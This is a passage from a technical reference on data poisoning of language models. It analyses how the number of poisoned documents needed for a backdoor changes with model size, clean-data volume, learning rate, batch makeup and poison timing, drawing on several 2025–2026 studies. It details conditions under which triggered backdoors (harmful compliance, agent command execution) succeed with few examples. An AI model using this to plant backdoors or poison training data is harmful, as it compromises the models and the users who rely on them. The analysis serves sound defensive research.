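These figures are this reference's own calculations, not published results. The threshold could also have fallen, from just under 250 documents to just over 100, in which case the same calculation gives about 30 documents at 15 trillion tokens. The final results are therefore consistent with a threshold anywhere from 30 to 840 documents at that size. If the threshold were a fixed proportion of the corpus, 250 documents at 260 billion tokens would scale to about 14,400 at 15 trillion.

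The training curves narrow the range, mostly by lowering its upper end. If the threshold rose with scale, larger models should have needed more poisoned documents before they began to learn the backdoor, but the smallest model needed the most. The comparison least favourable to the count rule leaves that model out. It uses only the 2-billion-parameter model, which began to learn the backdoor after about 110 poisoned documents, and the 13-billion-parameter model, which began after 150. That is an increase of a third while the data grew 6.5-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.15. At that rate, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would begin to learn the backdoor after about 280 poisoned documents. The runs with 500 poisoned documents show no such increase with scale, so even 0.15 is probably too high.

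A threshold in the low hundreds of documents is thus the best estimate for this backdoor in a compute-optimal model of that scale, which would have 750 billion parameters. However, this estimate assumes a corpus 58 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues used, and the corpora for their compute-optimal models span only a factor of 22. A pattern can easily break down that far beyond the data. Anthropic says it remains unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

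### What more data does when the model stays the same

The threshold's flatness as models and their training data grow together could mean that neither model size nor data size has an effect, or that their effects cancel out. Souly and colleagues lean towards some cancelling, writing that larger models may be easier to poison if extra clean data weakens the attack at least slightly.

Only the runs on half and double data changed the corpus size while keeping the model and the poison count fixed. For both model sizes, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded on every corpus. The number needed could therefore have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 as the corpus grew fourfold, which allows b to be as high as 0.66.

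The curves also give a tighter limit here. In the 600-million-parameter model, the sharp rise came after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents on all three corpora. If dilution explained that whole range, with the rise at 150 on half the data and at 250 on double, b would be about 0.37. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the range was 100 to 200, which allows a b of up to 0.5. In Anthropic's charts, however, the rise came at about the same count whatever the size of the corpus, so a value of zero fits well. The charts show no sign of dilution, and the upper limits are loose only because the range of corpus sizes is narrow and the charts are coarse.

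| Runs compared | What grew | Highest exponent the final results allow | Highest exponent the curves allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Data and model, data 21.7-fold | b − a = 0.30 | about 0.15 |
| 600 million parameters, half to double data | Data alone, 4-fold | b = 0.66 | about 0.37 |
| 2 billion parameters, half to double data | Data alone, 4-fold | b = 0.66 | about 0.50 |

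The experiments limit b by itself much less tightly than they limit the difference, and the threshold for an overtrained model depends on b by itself. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 250 documents with no dilution, about 1,300 if b is 0.37 and about 5,000 if b is 0.66. The experiments therefore don't rule out that overtraining offers some protection, though 5,000 documents would still make up only 0.00006% of the tokens.

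The experiments also came nowhere near the overtraining common in released models. The half and double runs used between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the typical released model with 1 to 10 billion parameters has been trained on about 1,000. A model that has already learned most of what it can from its corpus may be affected differently by a rare, surprising document than one that is still improving quickly, but the 72 runs don't show which way the difference would go.

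Comparing the 250-document and 500-document runs of the same model provides some further evidence. With 500 documents the poison is twice as dense, so by the time the model has trained on 120 poisoned documents, it has seen only half as much clean text. Yet in the 7-billion and 13-billion models, the backdoor began to form after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both runs. This suggests that extra clean text does little to dilute the poison at these sizes, where Souly and colleagues never varied the corpus itself. The comparison is confounded, though, because the model in the 500-document run is also at an earlier point in its training when it reaches the 120th poisoned document.

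### What a larger model does when the data stays the same

Two of the runs also test the effect of model size, because they trained models that differ 3.3-fold in size on almost the same amount of text. The 600-million-parameter model's double corpus had 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model's half corpus had 20 billion. The smaller model's rise came between 150 and 250 poisoned documents, and the larger one's between 100 and 200. This weakly suggests that the larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples. The midpoints give an a of about 0.24, but the two ranges overlap, so the true value could be zero.

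Two experiments from 2026 support the same conclusion more strongly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (title shortened) inserted a backdoor through adapter fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same series.

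The other is the work of Hu and colleagues, including Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on the 2025 experiments. The team planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. Their main runs kept both the poison count and the poison rate (0.1% of tokens) the same for every model size. They then gave each model clean post-training and tried every test prompt 32 times, counting the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the command at least once. With the more effective of their two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts at 600 million parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

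That is a steep rise, but results varied widely between seeds, with the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranging from 24% to 84%. The rise also isn't a direct measure of a. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining the planted association through post-training, which is different from learning it from fewer documents. Before post-training, the success rates were 8%, 3% and 30%, with no steady trend. But those figures are weak evidence of what the models had learned, because a base model hasn't yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives its requests.

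If larger models do need fewer poisoned documents (a > 0), the flat threshold in the 2025 experiments (b − a close to zero) implies that clean data dilutes the poison (b > 0), which would conflict with the count rule. Overtraining would then give some protection, and a very large model trained on relatively little data would be easier to poison. The measurements are too coarse to distinguish this from the simpler possibility that both exponents are close to zero.

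### An independent test with brand preferences

The most useful independent check so far is of untriggered poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained five models from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison consisted of short questions and answers favouring one company over a competitor. For each pair of companies, the researchers repeated 40 of these to reach poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens.

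To measure the effect, they gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and recorded how often the model assigned the attacker's version a higher probability. An unpoisoned model did so a little over half the time. The poison's effect is the percentage-point increase over that baseline, averaged over three pairs of companies.

Graf and colleagues describe the effect in base models as roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at the higher poisoning rates. At 0.1%, the effect was between 19 and 21 points for every size, which looks like a ceiling. At 0.001%, where the effect had room to change, it grew steadily from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. If the effect depended only on the proportion of poisoned data, it should have been the same at every size.

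Because the corpora grew with the models, some runs contain almost the same amount of poison in very different amounts of clean text. The table compares these runs, using poisoned token counts calculated from the size of each corpus.

| Poisoned tokens in each run | Smaller model and poison rate | Effect | Larger model and poison rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 284,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | +11.1 |
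| 600,000 and 520,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 2.6 and 2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1% | +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 6.0 and 5.2 million | 150 million, 0.1% | +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | +18.7 |

In every row the larger model trained on nine to eleven times as much text, and the poison rate was a tenth as high. The effects are still close in three of the four rows. The bottom two rows are weak evidence because the effect on both models is near its maximum. The top two are more informative, but their results differ. At around 270,000 poisoned tokens the larger model was affected slightly more. At around 560,000 it was affected clearly less, only partly because it had seen slightly less poison. An exponent of zero would fit the first comparison, and a modest positive exponent would fit the second. An exponent of one would fit neither, since the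 larger model would then need ten times as much poison for the same effect.

So the near-constant number of poisoned documents isn't specific to gibberish, triggers or one team's training code. But these models were small and were trained on the same 40 texts many times, and ordinary web text does little to determine a mild preference between two companies. Graf and colleagues also found that post-training removed more of the effect in larger models, though this is a separate question from how much poison it takes to produce the effect.

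### Does 250 carry over to other behaviours?

Souly and colleagues say that they explored a narrow subset of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety training than to make a model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of hidden compromises in systems of AI agents, makes the same point in criticising how far the result can be generalised. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was also much smaller than frontier mixture-of-experts models. The result makes it more plausible that someone could poison a developer's data, but it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data under complex conditions.

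Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the number as a general benchmark. Graf and colleagues use it as the target when they estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to post comments on, although they used a different kind of poison and did not measure a threshold for it.

A number of poisoned documents that is enough for one backdoor can fail almost completely for another, as Hu and colleagues found with their agent backdoor. In additional runs, they trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on near-compute-optimal corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, respectively, using fixed numbers of poisoned documents. With 250 documents, the backdoor never succeeded after post-training in any model they tried, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4%.

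Part of the gap comes from document length. Judging by the rates that Hu and colleagues report, their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens. But even 2,500 of them had almost no effect, although they contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. The behaviour that Hu and colleagues tested is harder to learn, and it also had to survive post-training, which the gibberish backdoor did not have to do in the experiments with 250 documents.

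This shows that 250 documents are not always enough, but not whether the number needed stays constant as models and corpora grow. A harder behaviour could require 100,000 documents regardless of corpus size. Testing this would require measuring the threshold at several scales, and the data from Hu and colleagues are too noisy for that. With 50,000 documents and their rarer trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each from a single run. The middle model's rate was higher than in any of the three runs of the same model with the same trigger at four times the poison rate, so chance probably played a large part.

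Other work from 2026 builds on the 2025 result without repeating it. *SilentCall* (2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share did not, which agrees with the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes a mathematical mechanism for why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) cites the result but measures how much a given poison rate harms a model's predictions on clean text. It found that this harm depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed, so results on ordinary performance at one scale can't be assumed to hold at another.

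The follow-up studies that trained models from scratch used smaller models, with 4 billion parameters for Hu and colleagues and 1.3 billion for Graf and colleagues. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but say that confirming this would take more pretraining compute than they had. The 13-billion-parameter runs of 2025 therefore remain the largest of these tests, and the biggest open models have at least 50 times as many parameters.

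## Does the rule hold in fine-tuning, and what else changes the number needed?

Fine-tuning a model takes far less compute than pretraining one, so experimenters can vary the amount of clean data much more. In the pretraining runs that kept model size fixed, Souly and colleagues increased the corpus only fourfold, which left a wide range of possible values for the dilution exponent b. In fine-tuning, they increased the clean data a hundredfold, again with model size fixed, so a change in size couldn't hide an effect of the extra data.

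In fine-tuning and short stretches of resumed pretraining, they also varied how far each gradient step moves the model, how many poisoned examples share a batch, and when in training the poisoned examples appear. Some of these choices changed the number of poisoned examples needed more than the hundredfold increase in clean data did.

### A hundred times as much clean data

The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model already trained to refuse harmful requests. The poisoned examples trained it to comply when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues scattered them at random among 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, trained for a single pass, and ran each combination five times. The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger or contained only a near-copy of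 it, so the poison had created a backdoor rather than just weakening the safety training.

Souly and colleagues repeated this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that outsiders can fine-tune only through the company's service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, although GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They couldn't find out why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. The service may use a different learning rate or train only a small set of added parameters, or the size of the model may be responsible.

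A second backdoor made GPT-3.5 answer English questions in German. This is a cleaner test because it doesn't require judging how harmful an answer is, and a more capable model doesn't automatically score higher. The training sets contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 pairs of questions and answers. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That range is 5–9% of the examples in the smallest set and 0.05–0.09% of those in the largest.

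These figures limit b more tightly than the pretraining runs did. In the case least favourable to the count rule, the threshold was 50 examples in the smallest set and 90 in the largest, which gives

b = ln(90/50) / ln(100) ≈ 0.13

or about 9% more poison for each doubling of the data. (This is this reference's arithmetic, not a published result.) The curves from pretraining allowed values up to about 0.37 for the model with 600 million parameters. But the evidence at the largest size is thin. Training on 100,000 examples was expensive, so most poison counts there got a single run and none got more than two. Souly and colleagues also note that the clean data, all of it questions and answers in English, was much less varied than a pretraining corpus.

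Tan, Huang and Li (2025) also found this pattern, with a different backdoor. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, they trained models to reply with a single word of agreement when the trigger was present, using training data that contained no harmful responses. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Whatever the size of the model or the dataset, about 50 poisoned examples were enough to make the reply nearly certain. After agreeing, the 1-billion-parameter model usually went on to comply. It gave harmful answers to about 80% of harmful requests with the trigger and fewer than 15% without it.

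The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the data. In those runs, the poisoned prompts were harmful requests. When Tan and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the one-word reply took about 150 poisoned examples to become reliable, and the 1-billion-parameter model complied with only about 20% of harmful requests. For the agent backdoor in *SilentCall*, no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. The thresholds stay fairly constant within each experiment but differ by a factor of 15 between experiments.

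### The curves fitted to these results

Souly and colleagues also searched for formulas to predict the success rate from the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset. They used symbolic regression, in which a program builds many candidate formulas from basic operations such as multiplication and exponentiation, keeps the ones that fit best, and varies them further. They chose the simplest formula with an average error below about one percentage point.

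| Experiment | Fitted formula | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful requests | ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β) | 0.7 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering in German | ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β) | 0.8 points |
| Pythia 6.9B, switching to German | ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β) | 1 point |

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones, not the regression slope in Bowen and colleagues. Some experiments below use Pythia, a family of open models.

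In the Llama formula, the size of the dataset affects only where the curve starts. With no poison, 0.86^β equals 1, so the success rate is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example makes the exponent 14% smaller. As the exponent approaches zero, n raised to that power approaches 1, and the success rate approaches a ceiling of 86%. A larger n starts the curve lower, but the exponent shrinks so quickly that the head start soon disappears:

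| Poisoned examples | Predicted success, n = 1,000 | Predicted success, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

In this formula, extra clean data therefore weakens the attack, but the effect is noticeable only when the attacker has barely enough poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis saw something similar in their image-text models.

To find the threshold count for a chosen success rate s, set ASR equal to s and take logarithms:

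ln(0.86/s) = 0.86^β · ln n

The poison count is still in an exponent, so getting it out takes a second logarithm:

N* = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/s)] / ln(1/0.86)

The dataset size n enters the formula as ln ln n, the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows very slowly. For 80% success, the formula becomes N* = (ln ln n + 2.63) / 0.151. This reference's calculation gives about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000, 34 for 100,000 and 38 for a billion. Squaring the dataset size, such as from a thousand examples to a million, always adds 4.6 poisoned examples.

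If that held in general, the count rule would be almost exactly right for any dataset a developer could collect, but there are good reasons not to rely on it so heavily.

The printed GPT-3.5 formula does not match the experiment it describes. Solving it for 80% success gives 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000, while Souly and colleagues report 50 to 90. Rounding may explain much of the gap, because the base of the exponent is printed as 0.9 and the number needed is very sensitive to it. A base of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, would give 54 and 63, inside the reported range. The number needed grows slowly with n under either base, but the printed formula is too imprecise to give the actual number of examples.

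A smaller problem with the Llama formula is that it can't give a compliance rate above 86%. Souly and colleagues examined one Llama model in more detail, poisoned with 100 examples out of 1,000, and it complied with 96% of triggered requests. A single run can easily differ from the median of five, but the 86% ceiling is probably not a real property of the attack.

In the Pythia formula, β probably counts batches of 1,024 poisoned examples, as the underlying experiment did. The formula reaches 80% success at β = 3.2, which would then mean about 3,300 examples. It can't mean three examples, because that would be an implausibly small dose for a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

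The way Souly and colleagues chose their formulas also limits what the formulas can prove. They say they chose the simplest formula containing the success rate, the poison count and the dataset size (n), so n would appear in a fine-tuning formula even if clean data had no effect. (The Pythia formula leaves n out despite this criterion.) They warn that many functions look alike over the range they tested, and that adding or removing a few results, or allowing different operations in the search, can produce a different equation. For GPT-3.5, a power law rising from 50 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 to 90 at n = 100,000 would also be consistent with the range in the text. At n = 1 billion, it gives about 290 examples, while the printed formula gives 43. The data are not enough to choose between the two, and a billion is ten thousand times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment.

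### Poisoned examples that share a batch

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining from checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter version, with poison in the data. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), the original run took 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, each batch contained about 2.1 million tokens.

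In one test, Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, which had seen about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens of clean text. They trained each on ten batches of only poisoned sequences. All three checkpoints learned the backdoor equally quickly, with a high success rate after four batches. The researchers used the same learning rate for all three so that differences in step size couldn't mask an effect of the clean data.

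Three limitations weaken this support for the count rule. The dose rose in steps of 1,024 examples, so the threshold could have shifted by several hundred without being detected. All the clean text came before the poison, whereas in a real corpus the two would be mixed. From step 95,000, Pythia was on its second pass through its data, so distinct clean text grew only 2.7-fold between the first checkpoint and the last.

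In other Pythia runs, which did mix poisoned and clean data, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned sequences within a batch and, separately, how often poisoned batches appeared among clean ones. When each poisoned batch contained the same share of poison, the backdoor formed after the same number of poisoned examples whether those batches came close together or far apart.

When more poisoned sequences shared a batch, the model needed slightly fewer steps to learn the backdoor but more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples but also on the number of gradient steps that include poison. A gradient step averages over its batch, so a hundred poisoned sequences in one batch all push the parameters from the same starting point and in much the same direction. If they are spread over a hundred batches, each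 one pushes the model from wherever the previous step left it.

Whether poisoned examples share a batch hardly matters to an attacker in pretraining, because a few hundred documents shuffled into a long run will almost never land in the same one. It can matter in fine-tuning. With batches of 128, 90 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 arrive about 11 to a batch, but in a set of 100,000 most of them arrive alone. If crowding makes each example less effective, adding clean data strengthens the attack by spreading the poisoned examples out, which could offset some real dilution. The GPT-3.5 experiments on answering in German avoid this problem because they used a batch size of one.

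A later paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), provides a counterexample to the idea about separate steps. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on lists of numbers. The poisoned lists came from a copy of the model instructed to answer in German, and the prompts for those lists all contained a particular user name. None of the training examples contained a German word, but after training on enough poisoned lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, the model began to answer ordinary questions in German when they included the name.

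At the usual batch size of 128, 400 poisoned lists had no effect and 500 had some. Clarke and colleagues then kept the poison count at 500 and changed the batch size, with three runs at each setting. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, the backdoor did not appear in any of the nine runs. With batches of 128, one run peaked at 30% success and the other two stayed at zero. With batches of 256, which held slightly more than one poisoned list on average, two runs peaked at 24% and the third at 2%.

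In batches of 16, nearly every poisoned list gets a gradient step to itself, and these runs took 16 times as many steps as those with batches of 256. If success depended on the number of separate steps that included poison, the small batches should have worked best, but they failed. The reason may be the type of poison. A passage that visibly switches into German is a direct example of the behaviour, while a list of numbers carries only a faint statistical trace of it. According to OpenAI's fine-tuning documentation, larger batches mean less frequent updates with lower variance. A faint trace may therefore be learnable only when the batch is large enough to average out the noise. This explanation is a guess, because there were only three runs per batch size and the results were erratic. Still, there is clearly no general rule that lets a defender convert a number of examples into a number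 of effective exposures.

### The learning rate

The learning rate controls how far each gradient step moves the parameters. OpenAI's service doesn't let customers set it directly, but they can choose a multiplier that scales it. Souly and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 for their main experiments on GPT-3.5. They then repeated the German backdoor experiment on datasets of 1,000 examples with multipliers from 1 to 16.

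At a learning rate setting of 16, the attack passed 80% success with 20 poisoned examples, but at a setting of 1 it needed 90. This sixteenfold increase in the learning rate reduced the number needed by a factor of 4.5, while a hundredfold change in the amount of data changed it by a factor of 1.8 at most. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

By this reference's arithmetic, the threshold rose roughly with the inverse square root of the learning rate. It makes sense that a lower learning rate requires more poisoned examples, since each one moves the model less far towards the backdoor. If that were the only effect, the threshold would have risen sixteenfold, to 320. One possible explanation for the smaller rise is that a lower learning rate also weakens the training steps on clean examples, which then undo less of the poison's effect.

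Developers usually begin a run with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, and then lower the rate gradually until the end. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports that warming up over the first 20% of steps made harmful fine-tuning considerably more effective, including against training methods meant to resist it. The later decline seems to matter less for poison that is spread evenly. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily while fine-tuning Llama, evenly mixed poison worked about as well as before, and the amount of clean data still had little effect.

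### Early, late or evenly spread

All the results so far except the checkpoint test involve poison scattered throughout training. An attacker can't always count on that, because a developer may train on one source before another or put the best data last, as many now do in pretraining. Souly and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama with the poison concentrated at the beginning or the end. They moved the harmful requests paired with refusals along with the poison, so the rest of the training data was harmless.

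Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through training worked best. Putting them at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Putting them at the end worked about as well as spreading them evenly if there were enough of them, and 100 was plenty. But if the learning rate declined during the run, poisoned examples at the end did almost nothing, because the updates to the model were tiny by then.

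Only 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor when placed at the beginning of training, but not when placed at the end. Later training did not completely remove the backdoor. One would expect the reverse, because poisoned examples at the end have no clean training after them to undo their effect. The learning rate can't explain the difference, since it was constant in this comparison.

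The only difference is the harmless fine-tuning that came before the late poison. Souly and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning must have made the model harder to poison, perhaps by moving the parameters to a place from which the backdoor is more difficult to learn, but they say they have no good explanation. Late poison needed fewer examples to succeed when the model had trained on 1,000 examples in total instead of 10,000, which supports their conclusion.

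When all the clean data came before the poison, more of it raised the number of poisoned examples needed. This is an exception to the count rule, found in the same model and with the same backdoor that otherwise support it. It also seems to conflict with the Pythia checkpoints, where earlier clean training made no difference. Both results can hold if the effect is small in absolute terms. An increase from, say, 20 needed examples to 50 is obvious in the Llama experiment but would not show up in one that adds poison a thousand examples at a time. The results may also differ because Pythia was resuming the same kind of training, whereas Llama had just begun to learn from a new kind of data.

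### How fast clean training wears a backdoor away

Because early poison failed, it also matters how long a backdoor lasts after the poison stops. This depends on what the model trains on next. In these experiments, the model continued training on clean data of the same kind, which is different from post-training that deliberately teaches different behaviour.

For Llama, the backdoor's success rate fell close to zero after about 100,000 clean examples, no matter how many poisoned examples had planted it.

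The backdoor faded more slowly in Pythia. Souly and colleagues trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five fully poisoned batches, then on clean text for the 995 steps left in the original schedule, or about 2 billion tokens. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 clean steps as it would between 100 and 1,000. Souly and colleagues describe the result as a somewhat successful attack from five batches out of 143,000. The learning rate was at its lowest by then, which would have slowed the backdoor's decline.

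The same clean training made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German when it saw a near-copy of the trigger. Its accuracy on those inputs soon recovered to almost 100%, well before the backdoor had faded. If the poisoned examples come early in training, the attacker may therefore have a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to find by accident. On benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge, the poisoned Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the original.

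Forgetting is also a reason to distrust the fitted Llama curve for very large datasets. With 34 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000, the model sees one about every 3,000 examples. With 38 in a billion, the average gap is 26 million examples, hundreds of times longer than the stretch of clean training that erased the backdoor in the same model. Unless the model forgets far more slowly when the poisoned examples are spread out, 38 could not be enough, and the threshold would have to start rising well before a billion. The experiments stopped at 100,000 examples, where the average gap was too short to test this.

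### One constant for each recipe

Several other choices change the number needed, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* measures some of them one by one. The model is a small classifier that detects malicious prompts, and the backdoor makes it label them harmless. With three runs at every poison count from 15 to 24, the average success rate rose from 31% to 94%. The increase was uneven, with 79% at 21 examples and 69% at 22, so the random seed can determine whether an attack works near the threshold.

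With 25 poisoned examples, the standard set-up reached 100%. Halving the number of added parameters that fine-tuning could adjust reduced this to 53%, and using a longer trigger made of more common words reduced it to 79%. With only five poisoned examples, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 58%, while the model with 1.5 billion showed no effect. These results come from a single dataset of about 550 examples, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other datasets, but developers and attackers routinely make these kinds of changes.

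The content of the clean data can matter as much as its quantity, and adding clean data sometimes makes the attack more successful. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a model trained only on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists raised the success rate to 72%. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still gave 0%, so the extra training time was not the cause. The model apparently learned to connect German with the name by seeing that lists without the name had no link to German. The effect disappeared when the clean data consisted of general instructions and answers instead.

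When there were few poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the backdoor, as dilution normally would. With 500 poisoned lists, success peaked at 10% and 24% in the two runs with 25,000 clean lists, and at 0% and 2% in the two with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, success stayed between 42% and 62% as the number of clean lists rose to 400,000. In this one experiment, clean data strengthened the backdoor, weakened it or had little effect, depending on the amount of poison, so no single value of b describes the results. The set-up is unusual, since most attackers would simply show the model the behaviour they want. But the fine-tuning sets used by Souly and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues provide a similar contrast, because they also contained harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals.

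The count rule thus holds in fine-tuning in a limited sense. If a developer keeps the model, learning rate, batch size and kind of data the same, and the poison is well mixed, a hundred times as much clean data barely changes the number of poisoned examples needed. That number depends on the training setup. Changing the learning rate within the range that OpenAI's customers can choose moves it from 20 to 90, and bunching the poisoned examples at one end of training can make the same number of them ineffective.

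This complicates Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining stays flat as models grow, because developers seldom scale up a model without changing how they train it. They usually train larger models with lower learning rates, which, judging by the fine-tuning evidence, should raise the number needed. Larger models may also learn more from each document, which should lower it. The flat number could be the net result of several such changes, so it may not apply if a developer uses an unusually high learning rate or saves web text for the end of training.

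## Why might clean data fail to dilute a backdoor?

The simplest explanation for the flat poison counts is that most clean data has no bearing on the trigger. A backdoor links a trigger to a behaviour, and the clean examples that weaken this link are mainly those that contain the trigger or something like it. If the trigger is a rare string of characters, a corpus may contain almost no such examples, and another trillion tokens of recipes and news reports will add hardly any.

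A very small classifier makes this concrete. Suppose it computes a score

s = w·x + (contributions from the rest of the input)

where x is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and w is the weight on the trigger. The gradient with respect to w is the slope of the loss at s multiplied by x. For a clean example without the trigger, x is zero, so the gradient is zero too and the training step leaves w where it was.

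The poison's average push on w per step is proportional to its share of the data, ε. Doubling the corpus by adding clean data halves that push but also doubles the number of steps (at the same batch size), so the total push stays the same. The intuition behind the proportion rule overlooks these extra steps. Dilution requires something that pushes w back down.

A language model separates inputs less cleanly, because nearly all its parameters help process every input. A training step on a recipe also changes layers that the trigger's signal passes through, and may accidentally weaken the link between the trigger and the backdoor behavior. Dilution should therefore be weak for a rare trigger, but not zero. It should be much stronger when the clean data often contains the trigger with its ordinary meaning or, for untriggered poisoning, when the clean data covers the same topic as the poisoned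 examples.

### The clean data that matters

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on topics. It attacks models that generate images from text. The poison needs no trigger and makes the model draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat for "dog".

These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, but few of the images concern any one word. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million images, over 92% of nouns appear with fewer than 240,000 images each, or 0.04% of the total. Even "dog" appears with only about 0.1%. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity.

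Researchers trained image-generating models from scratch on 1 million captioned images and attacked 121 concepts, one per model. On average, 2,260 of the clean images related to the attacked concept. Adding 500 images with mismatched captions made the model generate the wrong thing 77% of the time, and adding 1,000 raised that to 92%. The 500 images were only 0.05% of the training set, but they equalled 22% of the related clean images. More carefully optimised poison needed only about 100 images.

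When the researchers added clean images related to the concept, the number of optimised images needed for 90% success rose linearly, averaging 2% of the related clean images. The proportion rule therefore holds for this attack, but the proportion is of the related data, not the whole dataset. The table applies the 2% figure to three words in LAION-Aesthetic. Its numbers are this report's own calculations, and they extrapolate from models trained on about a million images to a collection hundreds of times larger.

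| Word | Related clean images | Poisoned images needed at 2% | Share of all 600 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 19.7 million | about 394,000 | 0.066% |
| dragon | 624,000 | about 12,500 | 0.0021% |
| alien | 72,000 | about 1,400 | 0.00024% |

The share of the whole dataset that must be poisoned differs by a factor of more than 270 between "portrait" and "alien", so no single poisoning rate could be the threshold for both.

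Poisoned images can outweigh clean ones even when they make up only 2% of the total. Shan and colleagues point out that clean images of a subject vary a great deal, so their gradients partly cancel, whereas the poisoned images they chose all push the model in the same direction.

Clean data from earlier training protected models much less. Shan and colleagues also attacked models that were already trained, including Stable Diffusion XL, during further training on 100,000 images. The models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related clean images. Two per cent of that is nearly 20,000, yet 1,000 mismatched images succeeded more than 90% of the time. If the concepts were as common in the new images as in the old ones, only about 160 of the new images concerned each concept, far fewer than the poisoned images. Souly and colleagues similarly found that Pythia learned a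 backdoor equally fast from checkpoints trained on very different amounts of clean text.

The Nightshade experiments also indicate how closely related two concepts must be for training on one to affect the other. With 100 poisoned images for one concept, Stable Diffusion XL drew that concept wrongly 85% of the time. The rate was 76% for the concepts nearest in meaning, 22% for more distant ones, and 5% for the 1,929 furthest away, which is no worse than an unpoisoned model. Since the poison did not affect the most distant concepts, clean pictures of ships, for example, probably do little to protect a model's concept of dogs.

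One formula can cover both backdoors and poisoned topics:

N* ≈ N₀ + κR

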